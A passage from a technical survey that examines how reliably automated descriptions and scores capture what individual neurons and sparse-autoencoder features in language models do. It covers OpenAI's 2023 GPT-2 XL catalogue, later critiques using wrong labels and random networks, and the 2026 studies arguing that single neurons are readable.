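The description leaves out one of the neuron's two meanings and still gets a nearly perfect score. The omission barely lowers the score because "invoice" produces a small activation, and large activations dominate the sums. If the neuron fired as strongly on "invoice" as on a planet, with real activations of 0, 0, 8, 0, 8, the same predictions would score about 0.61. If the word never appeared in the ten excerpts, leaving it out would not lower the score. This score is therefore worst at checking the weak and rare activations that sceptics worry about.

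The scale of the predictions doesn't affect the score either. A simulator that predicted 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 would also score 0.97, because multiplying every prediction by the same positive number doesn't change the correlation.

Mid-range scores are easy to overrate. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in activity that the predictions account for, after the best possible rescaling, so a score of 0.8 corresponds to 64% and a score of 0.15 to about 2%.

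### The results for GPT-2 XL

Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) report in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* that the average description scored 0.151 and that the most common scores in most layers were close to zero. OpenAI counted over 1,000 neurons with scores of at least 0.8, and a later count found 1,700. Either count is well under 1% of the model's neurons. According to OpenAI, most of these high-scoring neurons were not very interesting, and GPT-4 failed to explain many other neurons that were.

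People wrote better descriptions than GPT-4 did. Atkinson and Feucht report that people also preferred the descriptions with higher scores. This was a useful check, because the explainer could in principle have produced wording that let the simulator predict activity well but meant nothing to a human reader.

OpenAI found several ways to raise the scores. GPT-4 could generate possible counterexamples to its own description and revise it after seeing how the neuron responded to them. More capable explainers also wrote better descriptions. The largest gain came from describing directions instead of individual neurons. The team started from random directions in layer 10 and adjusted each one until its activity matched a simple description. These directions averaged 0.718, compared with 0.147 for neurons in the same layer. Because the team selected the directions for the same quality it then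 measured, the scores show that easily described directions exist, but not that the model uses them.

Scores fell sharply for larger subject models. OpenAI suggested this was because later layers may be harder to explain, and within GPT-2 XL, neurons in later layers did score lower. The drop made the method less promising for frontier models.

The team acknowledged that some neurons may do things too complex for a short description, or may represent concepts people have no word for. It also said it had a long way to go before such techniques could reveal behaviours like dishonesty.

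A re-analysis from October 2026 makes the average look even worse. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined 400 of the GPT-2 XL neurons and found that GPT-4's simulations averaged 0.160. The released files list the five top excerpts before the random ones, so Chen tried a rule that predicts activity throughout the first five excerpts and none afterwards. The rule scored 0.227 without using the description or the text. Chen devised it after looking at the data, and GPT-4 did not have the benefit of it. Still, the result shows that someone who knew only which excerpts were the most active, and not which words activated the neuron, would have outscored the average description.

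### Testing the best descriptions

A defender of the method could reply that the score identifies the good descriptions, so a safety team could use only those. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested this within months in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. Their co-author Potts defended interpretability against its sceptics two years later. They drew 300 descriptions at random from the 1,700 that scored at least 0.8.

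The researchers first checked whether each neuron fired on everything its description covered, and on nothing else. GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted the description and put each in a sentence. A manual check found more than 95% of these sentences valid. The researchers recorded whether the neuron fired on each one. They also searched a large body of text for strings on which the neuron fired, and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the description covered them.

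On average, the neurons fired on 64% of the strings that their descriptions covered, and the descriptions covered 50% of the strings on which the neurons fired. A neuron described as "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another, and it also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. The descriptions did contain information, since a measure that combines the two percentages was 0.56 for them and zero for descriptions paired with random neurons. But an engineer who used one of these neurons to detect what its description names would, on average, miss more than a third of the cases, and half of the detections in this test would be false.

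Part of the gap between this result and the high scores comes from a stricter standard. Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero as firing, so a faint stray response counted as much as a strong one. The rest comes from the way OpenAI chose its excerpts. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a neuron fires only on "2000", but its description also includes "2001". The error can be caught only if the scoring excerpts contain "2001". If one excerpt in a thousand does, five random excerpts will include it about 0.5% of the time, so the description can almost always get a perfect score.

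All 300 scores in the sample lay between 0.8 and 1, and within that range a higher score did not go with greater accuracy (the correlation was −0.1). A safety team therefore could not have got more reliable descriptions just by requiring a higher score. The score may still help tell good descriptions from bad ones across a wider range.

Vague wording was another problem. More than 30% of the descriptions in OpenAI's dataset contain the phrase "related to". A description such as "mentions of pizza and related food items" could cover every Italian dish or only the toppings, and it is hard to prove wrong without a clear boundary.

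### Swapping a neuron's value

The second half of the study tested what the neurons do. GPT-2 XL can complete "The year after 2000 is" with 2001. If a neuron carries the year, setting it to its value from that prompt while the model reads "The year after 2023 is" should change the answer from 2024 to 2001. Researchers call this an interchange intervention. It tests more than ablation does because the output has to change to a particular answer, not just get worse.

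Huang and colleagues swapped neuron values in tasks that involve numbers, verbs, times and places, such as converting miles to kilometres or naming a country's capital. About 80,000 neurons, 27% of the total, have descriptions about these concepts. For each task, they ranked a layer's neurons by how well the relevant description had scored. They then swapped the values of the top 1%, then 6%, and so on up to the whole layer, and counted how often the model gave the predicted answer.

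Neurons chosen by description did about as well as neurons chosen at random. Number neurons were the one exception, but although they did better than chance, they still fell far short of neurons chosen because their activity best tracked the relevant words. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons ranked by activity in this way accounted for 80% of the effect, so the descriptions were a poor guide to which neurons mattered. The researchers found no task on which swapping a single neuron was enough.

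The result undermines the most obvious use of a catalogue, which is to look up a dangerous concept and edit the neurons listed under it. On most of these tasks, an engineer who did that would have done no better than one who picked neurons at random. The result doesn't contradict the 2023 paper, because OpenAI had never claimed that its descriptions covered effects on the output.

### Transluce's catalogue of an open model

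In October 2024 the research group Transluce released descriptions of all 458,752 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta. Choi and colleagues kept the 2023 design but trained both the explainer and the simulator specifically for their tasks.

They described each neuron's two poles separately, using excerpts from web pages and chat conversations. One neuron's negative pole fires on places in the Pacific Northwest, and its positive pole fires on phrases such as "east coast". They got better descriptions by highlighting the tokens with high activations instead of printing a number beside every token.

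Their most effective change was to write many descriptions and keep the best. For one neuron in the last layer, five attempts scored 0.04, 0.28, 0.86, 0.01 and 0.08. The best description listed word fragments such as "stab", "LAB" and "CAB", while the worst referred to "specific terms related to technical information". The team had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, write 50 descriptions per pole for 2,000 neurons, then trained it on the highest-scoring ones so that its first attempts would be better. The trained model wrote 25 descriptions for each pole in the full catalogue, and the team kept the one with the highest score.

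Making so many attempts required a cheap simulator. OpenAI's method had used a large model to assign a probability to each number from 0 to 10, then took the probability-weighted average as the predicted activation. Choi and colleagues instead trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama to output the activation directly, first on randomly chosen descriptions and then on the best ones. The whole catalogue cost about $21,000, or 4.6 cents per neuron.

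For a human comparison, the researchers had four experts describe a few neurons. They then chose the expert whose descriptions scored most consistently, a member of their own team, to describe 100 neurons. This person could see each description's score and revise it, and spent about 3.6 minutes on each neuron. The table gives the average scores on fresh excerpts.

| Simulator | Transluce's explainer | Human expert | Neurons on which the explainer won |
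|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, trained for the task | 0.61 | 0.55 | 75 of 100 |
| Llama 70B, prompted as in 2023 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 65 of 100 |

The explainer beat the expert with both simulators, so its lead probably doesn't come from the simulator's training. But the same descriptions of the same neurons scored 0.61 with one simulator and 0.38 with the other, so a good part of the apparent progress since 2023 may come from better simulators. Choi and colleagues point out that a trained simulator can learn patterns linking descriptions to activity that no person would recognise, and so may favour descriptions that are less useful to people. Their scoring set also overrepresented strong activations, with 20 top excerpts to 5 random ones.

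Even so, the catalogue weakened the argument that scores fall as models grow. Llama-3.1-8B has about five times as many parameters as GPT-2 XL, yet its neurons scored much higher, even with the prompted simulator. Its scores also fell from layer 1 to layer 11 and then rose, rather than declining steadily with depth.

The descriptions helped users of Transluce's inspection tool trace some known failures of the model to misleading associations that nobody had noticed before. But users also found "bible" neurons that were active on text unrelated to the Bible. Choi and colleagues concluded that applications such as steering need descriptions that are accurate about where a neuron does not fire. Huang and colleagues had found the earlier set of descriptions weak in this respect.

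### Later work on automatic description

Much of the later work concerned features. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, presented at ICML 2025, introduced an open pipeline for describing SAE features and five new ways to score the descriptions. Writing a catalogue of descriptions is no longer the hard part. EleutherAI, an open-source research group, estimated that its pipeline could describe 1.5 million GPT-2 features for $1,300, or about a tenth of a cent each, compared with about $200,000 using earlier methods.

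*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) trained language models to describe a feature of Llama-3.1-8B from the feature's vector. Some of these descriptions got higher simulator scores than the existing labels used as the reference. This is encouraging for the method and a reason not to judge new descriptions by how closely they match the existing labels.

For neurons, the clearest successor is *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026), which allows a neuron several descriptions instead of one. One software agent lists everything that might explain the excerpts that activate a neuron most strongly. Other agents break the list into separate conditions and group those that belong together. An agent then writes a description for each group and revises it based on its score, with little improvement after five rounds. In the layers tested, the system found about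 five meanings per neuron in Llama-3.1-8B and between two and three in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. Average scores ranged from 0.39 to 0.66, of which revision contributed 0.05 to 0.10.

These scores aren't directly comparable with Transluce's, because Liu and colleagues define the best description of a group as the one that predicts the neuron's activity on that group's passages, which is easier than predicting everything the neuron does. Their approach would handle the planet-and-invoice neuron better than a single description could, but only if "invoice" appears among the strongest excerpts, since revision can't add it otherwise.

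The 2023 score is still in use. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) uses Gemini Flash, a Google model, as the simulator, but keeps the scale from 0 to 10 and the correlation. Goodfire reported much better predictions for neurons in its November 2026 tests. Public catalogues have also grown far beyond GPT-2 XL. On 9 November 2026, Neuronpedia, a site where anyone can browse a model's parts, announced on its blog, *The Residual Stream*, that it had 8.6 million neurons from nine models and 1.3 million explanations from its users.

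### What a high score licenses

Suppose an auditor finds a neuron in one of these catalogues with the description "text that reads like a test" and a score of 0.9. The score means that a particular simulator, given that description, predicted most of the variation in the neuron's activity on a particular mix of excerpts. She should name the simulator and the mix, because changing either could change the score a lot. She can also reasonably expect most of the neuron's strongest responses to be to text of this kind, which is a good reason to examine it before thousands of others.

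She still has to check whether the neuron fires on her company's own safety tests, which other inputs activate it more weakly, and whether it affects the model's answers. These checks are quick for one neuron but not for many, so the score is most useful for choosing which neurons to check.

Even that use assumes that a wrong description would have scored lower. Researchers can test this by scoring descriptions they know to be wrong, and many of the measures in use fail to give them lower scores.

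## Checks with wrong labels, random networks and repeated runs

An easy way to get a description that is certainly wrong is to spoil a correct one. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) used this approach to test 18 metrics for scoring descriptions, most of them from earlier studies of image and language models. Almost all of these metrics compare two lists, though they look very different. One list records how strongly the neuron fires on each passage or image. The other records whether the description applies there, according to human raters, a labelled dataset or another model. A formula then turns the two lists into one number.

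The researchers spoiled the second list in two ways. In the missing labels test, they deleted a random half of the places where the description applied, which made the list too narrow. In the extra labels test, they added random places until the list was twice as long, which made it too broad. A usable metric should give the description a lower score when its list is spoiled. A metric passed if its score fell by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90% of neurons in each test. The researchers ran both tests on real neurons and probes in eight settings, and on imaginary neurons that matched a concept perfectly.

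To see how a metric can fail, suppose that 100 out of 100,000 passages are about volcanoes, and a neuron fires equally strongly on exactly those. The correct description, "volcanoes", covers all 100. "Active volcanoes" covers only 50, and "volcanoes and glaciers" covers all 100 plus another 100 on which the neuron doesn't fire.

| Metric | "Volcanoes" | "Active volcanoes" | "Volcanoes and glaciers" |
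|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (share of passages where the lists agree) | 1 | 0.9995 | 0.999 |
| Share of firing passages that the description covers | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Share of covered passages on which the neuron fires | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Overlap (passages in both lists, divided by passages in either) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Correlation over all passages | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Correlation over 25 top and 25 random passages | 1 | about 0.58 | usually 1 |

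Accuracy barely changes because the neuron is inactive on nearly every passage, so a description that covered nothing would also get 0.999. The second row corresponds to a very common check, in which people judge whether the description fits the excerpts that activate the neuron most strongly. In the extra labels test, this metric's score did not fall for any neuron. The metric in the third row has the opposite weakness, because it favors descriptions that are too narrow.

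The last row is OpenAI's top-and-random method from 2023. Its score is wrong for "volcanoes and glaciers" because a sample of 25 random passages includes one about glaciers only about once in 40 attempts. In experiments by Oikarinen and colleagues, ordinary correlation fell for 99.9% of neurons when the description became too broad, but correlation on a top-and-random sample fell for only 60%. OpenAI's formula is therefore sound, and the problem is the choice of excerpts. A related score that Anthropic used for SAE features, also on top-and-random samples, failed too.

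Only five metrics passed: correlation, cosine similarity, the overlap measure in the table, and F1 and AUPRC, which both balance missed cases against false ones. Oikarinen and colleagues then tried the metrics on neurons whose function they already knew, such as the output neurons of an image classifier, and measured how reliably each metric ranked correct descriptions above incorrect ones. Ordinary correlation did best, averaging 0.88 out of 1, while the top-and-random version scored 0.66.

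These results also count against a check in which a model writes new passages to fit a description and researchers see whether the neuron fires on them. This check can show that a description is too broad, but not what it leaves out, because the passages cover only the meaning already described.

### Networks that have learned nothing

A metric that passes both tests responds to whether a description matches a neuron's activity, but that activity may still have nothing to do with what the model learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) investigated this for SAE features in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. As a null model, they used language models with random weights, which have learned nothing. They trained SAEs on these models, then had another model describe the features and score the descriptions in the usual way.

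They took open models from the Pythia family, with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and made several random versions of each. For one version, they replaced every weight with noise that had the same average and spread as the original weights. For another, they did the same but kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a model first represents each token. They also used the models from before the first training step. As a control, they fed the trained model fresh noise in place of each token's embedding, so the same token had a different input each time it appeared.

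The main score came from a task called fuzzing. A judge model reads a description and some passages with certain tokens marked, and decides whether the marks show where the feature fires. The score is the probability that the judge rates a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5. For the largest model tested, the trained and random versions had overlapping scores, while the control stayed near 0.5. The SAEs also rebuilt the internal states of trained and random models about equally well.

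A random network can produce features that are easy to describe because it still processes the same word in much the same way each time. An SAE can learn a feature that fires on the word "Paris", and "the word Paris" is a correct description that a judge can easily use. Heap and colleagues found signs of this when they measured how widely each feature's activity was spread across different tokens. In trained models, the spread grew in later layers, as one would expect if those layers handle more abstract ideas. In random models, it tended to stay low, with features that fired on only one or a few tokens.

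The researchers offer two hypotheses about where the structure comes from. Text may already be in superposition when it enters the network, and random layers may simply preserve this. The mathematics is easy to follow for a layer that only multiplies by a matrix. If the input is $x = Dz$, where $z$ is a list of mostly zeros that says which concepts are present, the output is

$$Wx = (WD)z$$

so the same short list of concepts describes the output, only with different directions. The other hypothesis is that random layers amplify such structure or even create it. In support of this, Heap and colleagues passed word vectors through a small random network and found that SAEs could then rewrite them more sparsely than before. They don't claim to know which effect is more important.

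The result has exceptions. Among the models Heap and colleagues tested, random versions of the smallest scored lower than random versions of the large ones, and Anthropic had found in 2023 that description scores did separate a trained one-layer model from a random one. In another study, SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from models trained on chess than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language may be unusual because its words and concepts are rare and meaningful before any model processes them.

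### Dictionaries with random parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the SAE instead. An SAE has an encoder, which works out how active each feature is, and a decoder, which adds up stored directions to rebuild the model's state. They froze either the encoder or the decoder at random values and trained everything else. In a milder "soft-frozen" version, each decoder direction could change during training but had to stay close to its random starting point.

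Most of the paper's tests used Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. In the main comparison, descriptions of the randomised SAEs' features were 87% accurate, against 90% for ordinary SAEs. The randomised SAEs also did about as well in a causal test, scoring 0.73 against 0.72. In this test, researchers swap feature values to try to change one fact without changing others. For example, they try to make the model place Paris in Japan without changing what it says about the language people speak there.

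The close match depends mostly on the soft-frozen version, so the comparison is less damaging than it sounds. A soft-frozen direction can turn by up to 37 degrees. In a space with 2,304 dimensions, the size of Gemma's internal state, two random directions are nearly always almost 90 degrees apart, so a turn of 37 degrees towards something useful is a lot of learning. Fully frozen SAEs usually did worse. In one set of runs, an ordinary SAE accounted for 85% of the variation in the model's state, compared with 58% for one with a frozen decoder and 60% for one with a frozen encoder. A frozen decoder also lowered the causal score to around 0.6. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of features had descriptions more than 70% accurate.

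In one test, however, SAEs with fully frozen decoders did as well as ordinary ones. Researchers looked for the single feature that best identified a concept, such as a positive review, and measured how well it did. At one setting, both kinds of SAE scored 0.70. Each SAE had almost 74,000 features, so some were bound to match any given concept by luck. Someone who searches millions of neurons for "deception" could also find a match by luck.

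Korznikov and colleagues also created artificial data with 3,200 known features packed into 100 dimensions. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, four SAE designs each accounted for 71% of the variation, but three found only 7–9% of the true features and the fourth found 43%. Nearly all the features they found were among the most common ones. This is a serious weakness for safety work, because such an SAE would be likely to miss a feature for a rare trigger.

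The researchers call their findings a critique of evaluation methods, "not a verdict against SAEs". That seems right, because the fully frozen versions did much worse on several tests. But a user who saw only the soft-frozen version's description scores would have had little reason to suspect a problem.

### Benchmarks that change their answer

A benchmark run twice on the same SAE should give roughly the same result. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) tested this for six measures in SAEBench, the standard suite of tests for SAEs, by running each measure five times on one SAE with different random seeds. The description score averaged 0.839 and varied so little that a gap of 0.016 between two single runs would be enough to trust. Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) averaged only 0.094 at one setting, and a gap between two runs would have to reach 0.083 to be trusted.

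TPP switches off the features that matter most to one probe and checks that probes for related properties still work. A similar measure, Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR), switches off features to remove a misleading association from a probe, such as one between being a doctor and being male. Both measures have worse problems than noise. When Chanin measured SAEs at intervals during training, both scores fell at some settings as training went on, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one.

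Chanin also tested some of the measures on artificial data with 16,384 known features. The tests included 35 trained SAEs and a perfect one that he built from the true features. At its usual setting, SCR ranked the perfect SAE below 11 of the trained ones. TPP scores had almost no relation to how well an SAE had recovered the true features. He recommends that researchers stop using both measures.

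Measures based on small probes did better. The most reliable one used 113 datasets, up from five in the older version, but even it had trouble separating variants of the same SAE design. The description score couldn't be tested on artificial data, because artificial features have no meaning to put into words. Its low noise is reassuring but doesn't show that it measures the right thing.

Chanin cites a finding by Paulo and Belrose that SAEs trained in the same way from different random starts share only about 30% of their features. A catalogue of features therefore depends partly on chance. Neurons have the advantage that every catalogue of a given model covers the same neurons, even if two explainers describe them differently.

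Researchers also can't safely rely on agreement between methods, because methods that rest on similar assumptions can make the same mistakes. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) compared three ways of estimating which SAE features in GPT-2 Small mattered for judging film reviews. The estimates correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80. But the average estimates correlated at only 0.28 or less with how much the model's output changed when the researchers steered the features.

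### One neuron, several datasets

The AI Frontiers essay's example of a BERT neuron whose pattern vanished on new text comes from *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, by Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), a well-known warning that a neuron's apparent meaning can change with the dataset. On questions from Quora, neuron 221 in BERT's last layer responded most strongly to those about the meaning of songs. On sentences from Wikipedia, it responded most strongly to those that began with dates and described historical events. On sentences from novels, it responded most strongly to those about people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. A researcher who used only one of these datasets could have written a confident description of the neuron that the other two contradicted.

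The researchers then gave annotators sets of ten sentences without saying whether a set contained a neuron's top results or a random selection. Two annotators judged each set, and both found a pattern in 80% of the neuron sets, compared with 14% of the random sets, so they weren't just imagining the patterns. But the neurons had an average of 2.5 different patterns each across four datasets. Random directions in the model's internal state also had patterns in 82% of cases, so a clear pattern was not evidence that a neuron was special.

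Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion mainly to the way BERT arranges sentences. It places similar sentences close together, and each dataset occupies its own region of the space. The ten sentences furthest in any direction therefore tend to be close together and have something in common, whether or not the direction is meaningful. Annotators also contributed to the illusion, since some found patterns much more readily than others.

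The BERT result may not carry over to today's catalogues, because the "neurons" in that study were single entries in the model's final internal state, not hidden units of an MLP. Nothing in a model's design makes such entries much more meaningful than other directions, so it isn't surprising that random directions did just as well. There is more reason to expect MLP neurons to be special, and Goodfire has since compared them with random directions. The warning about datasets applies to both kinds of neuron, because a description can only reflect the text it was based on.

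Varied text should help, though it may not be enough. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that its results may avoid the illusion because it studied neurons that promote one particular next token and used text from several sources. But it acknowledges that the illusion could return if a neuron's highest activations all came from one kind of text.

### What a guarantee can promise

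Researchers can calculate how much a neuron's description might depend on chance in the choice of data. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, December 2025) does this for image models. It covers methods that choose, from a list of candidate concepts, the one that best matches a neuron on a sample of images. Finding a human concept to match part of a network is like the reverse of ordinary training, which fits a network to a human concept, so the usual theory of how well results on a sample carry over to new data applies.

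Their main result says that, with high probability, the chosen concept is almost as good as the best one on the list:

$$\text{match of chosen concept} \ \ge\ \text{match of best concept} - 2r$$

Here $r$ is the largest error one should expect when estimating a match from the sample. When the match means accuracy,

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2m/\delta)}{2n}}$$

for $m$ candidate concepts, $n$ images and a probability $\delta$ that the guarantee fails. With 1,000 concepts, 10,000 images and a 5% chance of failure, $r$ is about 0.023. The chosen concept is then within about 4.6 percentage points of the best.

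Accuracy is one of the metrics that failed both sanity checks. If a neuron fires on one image in a thousand, a description that never applies is 99.9% accurate, which is within 4.6 points of perfect. The overlap measure passed, but its guarantee is weaker. If the neuron fires on 500 of the 10,000 images, the margin is up to about 0.21. For AUROC, another common metric, the margin depends on how common the concept is. If the concept appears in one image in a thousand, the margin is larger than 1, which guarantees nothing, and reducing it to 0.046 would take about 10 million images. The guarantees are therefore weakest for rare concepts, which may be the ones a safety team most needs.

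Yan and colleagues address the stability of labels by drawing many new samples from the original images, with repeats allowed, and choosing a concept for each sample. In their experiments they did this 100 times per neuron and kept the most frequent concepts until these accounted for at least 95 of the 100 choices. The resulting short list of possible meanings shows uncertainty that a single label leaves out, with a longer list indicating more uncertainty.

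The list has a guaranteed minimum chance of including the right concept under certain assumptions, including that the concept was among the candidates and that it matches the neuron better than every other candidate by a clear margin. Neither assumption is safe for a polysemantic neuron. Resampling also can't reveal the BERT illusion, because neuron 221 could look like a song neuron in every one of 100 new samples from the Quora questions. The guarantees don't cover inputs of a different kind from the original data, which are usually what a safety team worries about.

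### Which findings survive

Defenders of interpretability can rightly reply that the failure of an average score doesn't make any particular finding false, and most of the critics agree. Heap and colleagues explicitly do not claim that SAEs learn nothing extra from trained models. Suppose that 80% of features score above 0.8 in both a trained network and a random one. A high score then doesn't help an auditor decide whether training produced a given feature, but it isn't evidence against the feature either, so she needs some other kind of evidence.

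For some findings, such evidence exists. The case for curve detectors in InceptionV1 rests on seven arguments, none of which is an average description score. The difference in abstractness between trained and random Pythia models also holds, because the researchers measured it directly. Even the BERT study found directions that kept their meaning across datasets. In about 1.6% of the pairs of neurons and common tokens it examined, the token became steadily more frequent, or steadily less frequent, as the neuron's activity rose, and the trend was the same in all four datasets, which would almost never happen by chance.

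Claims about whole catalogues hold up much less well under these checks. A good average score for descriptions, or an SAE that rebuilds most of a model's state, is no longer enough evidence, because random networks and partly random SAEs can do nearly as well on some of the same measures. Claims that a catalogue is complete are weaker still, because SAEs recovered few of the rarer features from artificial data.

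The reply therefore holds only for findings that someone has checked individually, which are a tiny fraction of the entries in any large catalogue. Researchers adopted automatic scores because nobody could check the rest by hand.

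## The 2026 studies that returned to single neurons

Within six weeks in the autumn of 2026, three publications argued that researchers can read single neurons after all. Cammarata's essay and the companion paper by Tigges and colleagues came first, followed on 23 November by a study from the Anthropic Fellows Program. The three use different models, measures and definitions of a readable neuron, so their headline figures are hard to compare.

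None of the three had been peer reviewed when it appeared. Cammarata calls his essay a working hypothesis. Steven Boykey Sidley, a visiting professor at Rhodes University in South Africa, urged caution because nobody had yet verified the findings, according to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*. Goodfire, which IBTimes UK says was valued at $1.25 billion in February, sells interpretability, so it stands to gain if neurons turn out to be easy to read. Outsiders can check some of the work, though, because the Qwen models are open and Goodfire has put an atlas of neurons online.

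### A V shape, and an image model trained again

Cammarata's best-known example is 4e:55, the cat-and-car neuron of InceptionV1. After thousands of hours with the model, he looked again at a grid of images he had seen hundreds of times and asked what single thing the neuron might detect. Within about five seconds, he settled on a V shape. A cat's pointed face and the front of a car seen at an angle both have one. Head Topics reports that pool-table corners and bullet-train noses also activate the neuron, and that round shapes inhibit it. According to Hindustan Times, it doesn't fire for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

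The images that don't activate the neuron are the better evidence, because someone looking for a V can find one in most photographs. The V-shape account also implies that a snail's shell shouldn't activate the neuron, which could have turned out to be false. On 30 October Cammarata revised the essay to clarify that the neuron does detect cats and cars, and that the V shape is their common feature. This matters for anyone writing a catalogue entry, since "V shapes" would be too broad if the neuron responded much more to cats and cars than to other pointed things, and "cats and cars" leaves out the pool table. He says that InceptionV1 has more than a hundred such neurons, each detecting a pose that cars, dogs and other objects share.

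He also withdraws an example that had helped persuade the field of superposition. In 2019 he and Olah found a circuit in which a car detector seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. They thought the network was storing "car" in an unlikely combination of neurons, from which later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron recovers it from that combination. He never saw another circuit like it and knows of no other published example. This leaves superposition with much less support from image models than many researchers had assumed. Superposition can still happen, since Elhage and colleagues produced it in their toy networks.

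The retrained InceptionV1 is stronger evidence than any single neuron. Cammarata and his colleagues had once found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. He retrained the network with architectural improvements made since 2014 to help deep layers learn, and now finds 99–100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret. He kept the network's size and training data the same, so the architecture is the likely cause of the improvement. "Easy to interpret" is his own judgement, but anyone can browse the network to check it.

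He also retrained the original design, and its deep layers were messy again. This time he tracked the least legible neurons he could find throughout training. They were taking on related meanings rather than arbitrary ones, a pattern he calls recursive generalization. He had described the idea in part of a 2021 paper, before he could watch neurons grow.

If he is right, how readable a network's neurons are depends a good deal on its design, and some of the difficulty that researchers blamed on neural networks in general came from one design. But an image classifier can't plan or deceive, so evidence that reading neurons helps with safety has to come from language models.

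### From 1.7% to 90%

Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the poles in Qwen3-32B have a single main job, many of them with minor offshoots. He thinks another 7% or so have two related jobs, and he doesn't yet understand about 2–4%. He reports similar results in models with trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3. Many readers compare the 90% with the figure from his 2023 project at OpenAI, which found about 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. thezvi rightly objects that this is not a like-for-like comparison. Hindustan Times reports a third figure, from a new audit of GPT-2 XL, that helps show why.

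| Study | Model | What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | GPT-2 XL | Neurons that passed an automated test, on its most generous measure | 1.7% |
| Cammarata, 2026 | GPT-2 XL | Neurons with one main meaning, in a random sample of 500 | about 70% |
| Cammarata, 2026 | Qwen3-32B | Poles with one main job | about 90% |

In the 2023 test, a neuron could fail because GPT-4 wrote a poor description from a handful of excerpts, or because the simulator made poor use of a good one. For example, a neuron that fires on the second item of every list responds to one thing, but an explainer that considered only the topics of the passages would miss it. The 2026 audits test whether someone with modern AI tools can find one main meaning for a neuron. This tests the neuron itself, but the result depends more on the auditor's judgement.

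The audit of 500 neurons kept the model the same. On GPT-2 XL the share rose from 1.7% to about 70%, so 68 of the 88 percentage points between the two famous figures appeared without any change in the network. Only the other 20 or so could come from Qwen having cleaner neurons than GPT-2 XL. The margin of error for a random sample of 500 is about 4 points either way, too small to explain the rise. It is unclear how much of the 68 points comes from better descriptions and how much from an easier standard. Running OpenAI's 2023 score on the new descriptions of the same 500 neurons could settle this.

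Whatever the split, the result weakens one reason for abandoning neurons in 2023. If most neurons in GPT-2 XL have a main meaning, their low scores came largely from the tools. The result doesn't directly address another discouraging finding from that year, which didn't rely on simulation by a language model. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic had a person rate neurons of a one-layer model on a scale from 0 to 14, and the median neuron got 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. A one-layer model may, however, be a poor guide to larger ones.

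Cammarata doesn't put much weight on the 90% figure. He calls the audits preliminary and says he included a number because early readers felt lost without one. In the sets of neurons he has examined more closely, he thinks that about 97% are not arbitrary mixtures when only strong activations are considered, but these sets are small.

### What happens without the weak activations

Tigges and colleagues wanted more objective measurements. They reasoned that neurons could be the wrong unit of analysis in three ways. Single neurons might rarely have an identifiable role in the computation. They might respond strongly to too wide a range of inputs for a short description to cover. Or the descriptions might be too vague to predict when and how strongly a neuron fires. They tested these possibilities on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which has many small MLPs in each layer and sends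 each token through only a few of them.

The prediction error that rose by 2.9% when they switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations is the model's loss. This is the average, over many tokens, of

$$-\ln(p)$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the loss was 2 to begin with, a rise of 2.9% takes it to 2.058, and the probability of the correct token falls from about 13.5% to 12.8% on a typical token. That is a small price for removing more than nine activations in ten. It doesn't mean that the model could do without 92.2% of its neurons, because the weakest activations belong to different neurons on different text.

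An average can also hide uneven damage. If every passage had the same loss at first, a rise of 2.9% could mean a slightly higher loss on every passage, or no change on 99 passages in 100 and nearly four times the loss on the last. The paper has a section on restoring reasoning with "double-negative" activations, which hints that the damage was uneven. These activations occur when a neuron's gate match and up match are both negative, as in the strongest cases of the "again" neuron in OLMo-7B. They tend to be weak, because Swish never turns a negative gate match into a value below about −0.28. If reasoning needed restoring, some of the weak activations mattered to it.

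Tigges and colleagues investigated what the strong activations do by tracing which earlier neurons drive a neuron on a given piece of text and which later ones use its output. They then grouped similar cases into "modes". A neuron that always takes part in the same kind of circuit has one mode, even if the texts look very different. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect, and the rest had only a few modes.

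This is a better test than looking for a theme in a set of passages, because it shows how the rest of the network uses the neuron. Tigges and colleagues say they care mainly about what a neuron does in the computation, and only secondarily about whether the texts that activate it have similar meanings. A neuron could therefore count as clean even if those texts have nothing obvious in common.

### Predicting a neuron from its description

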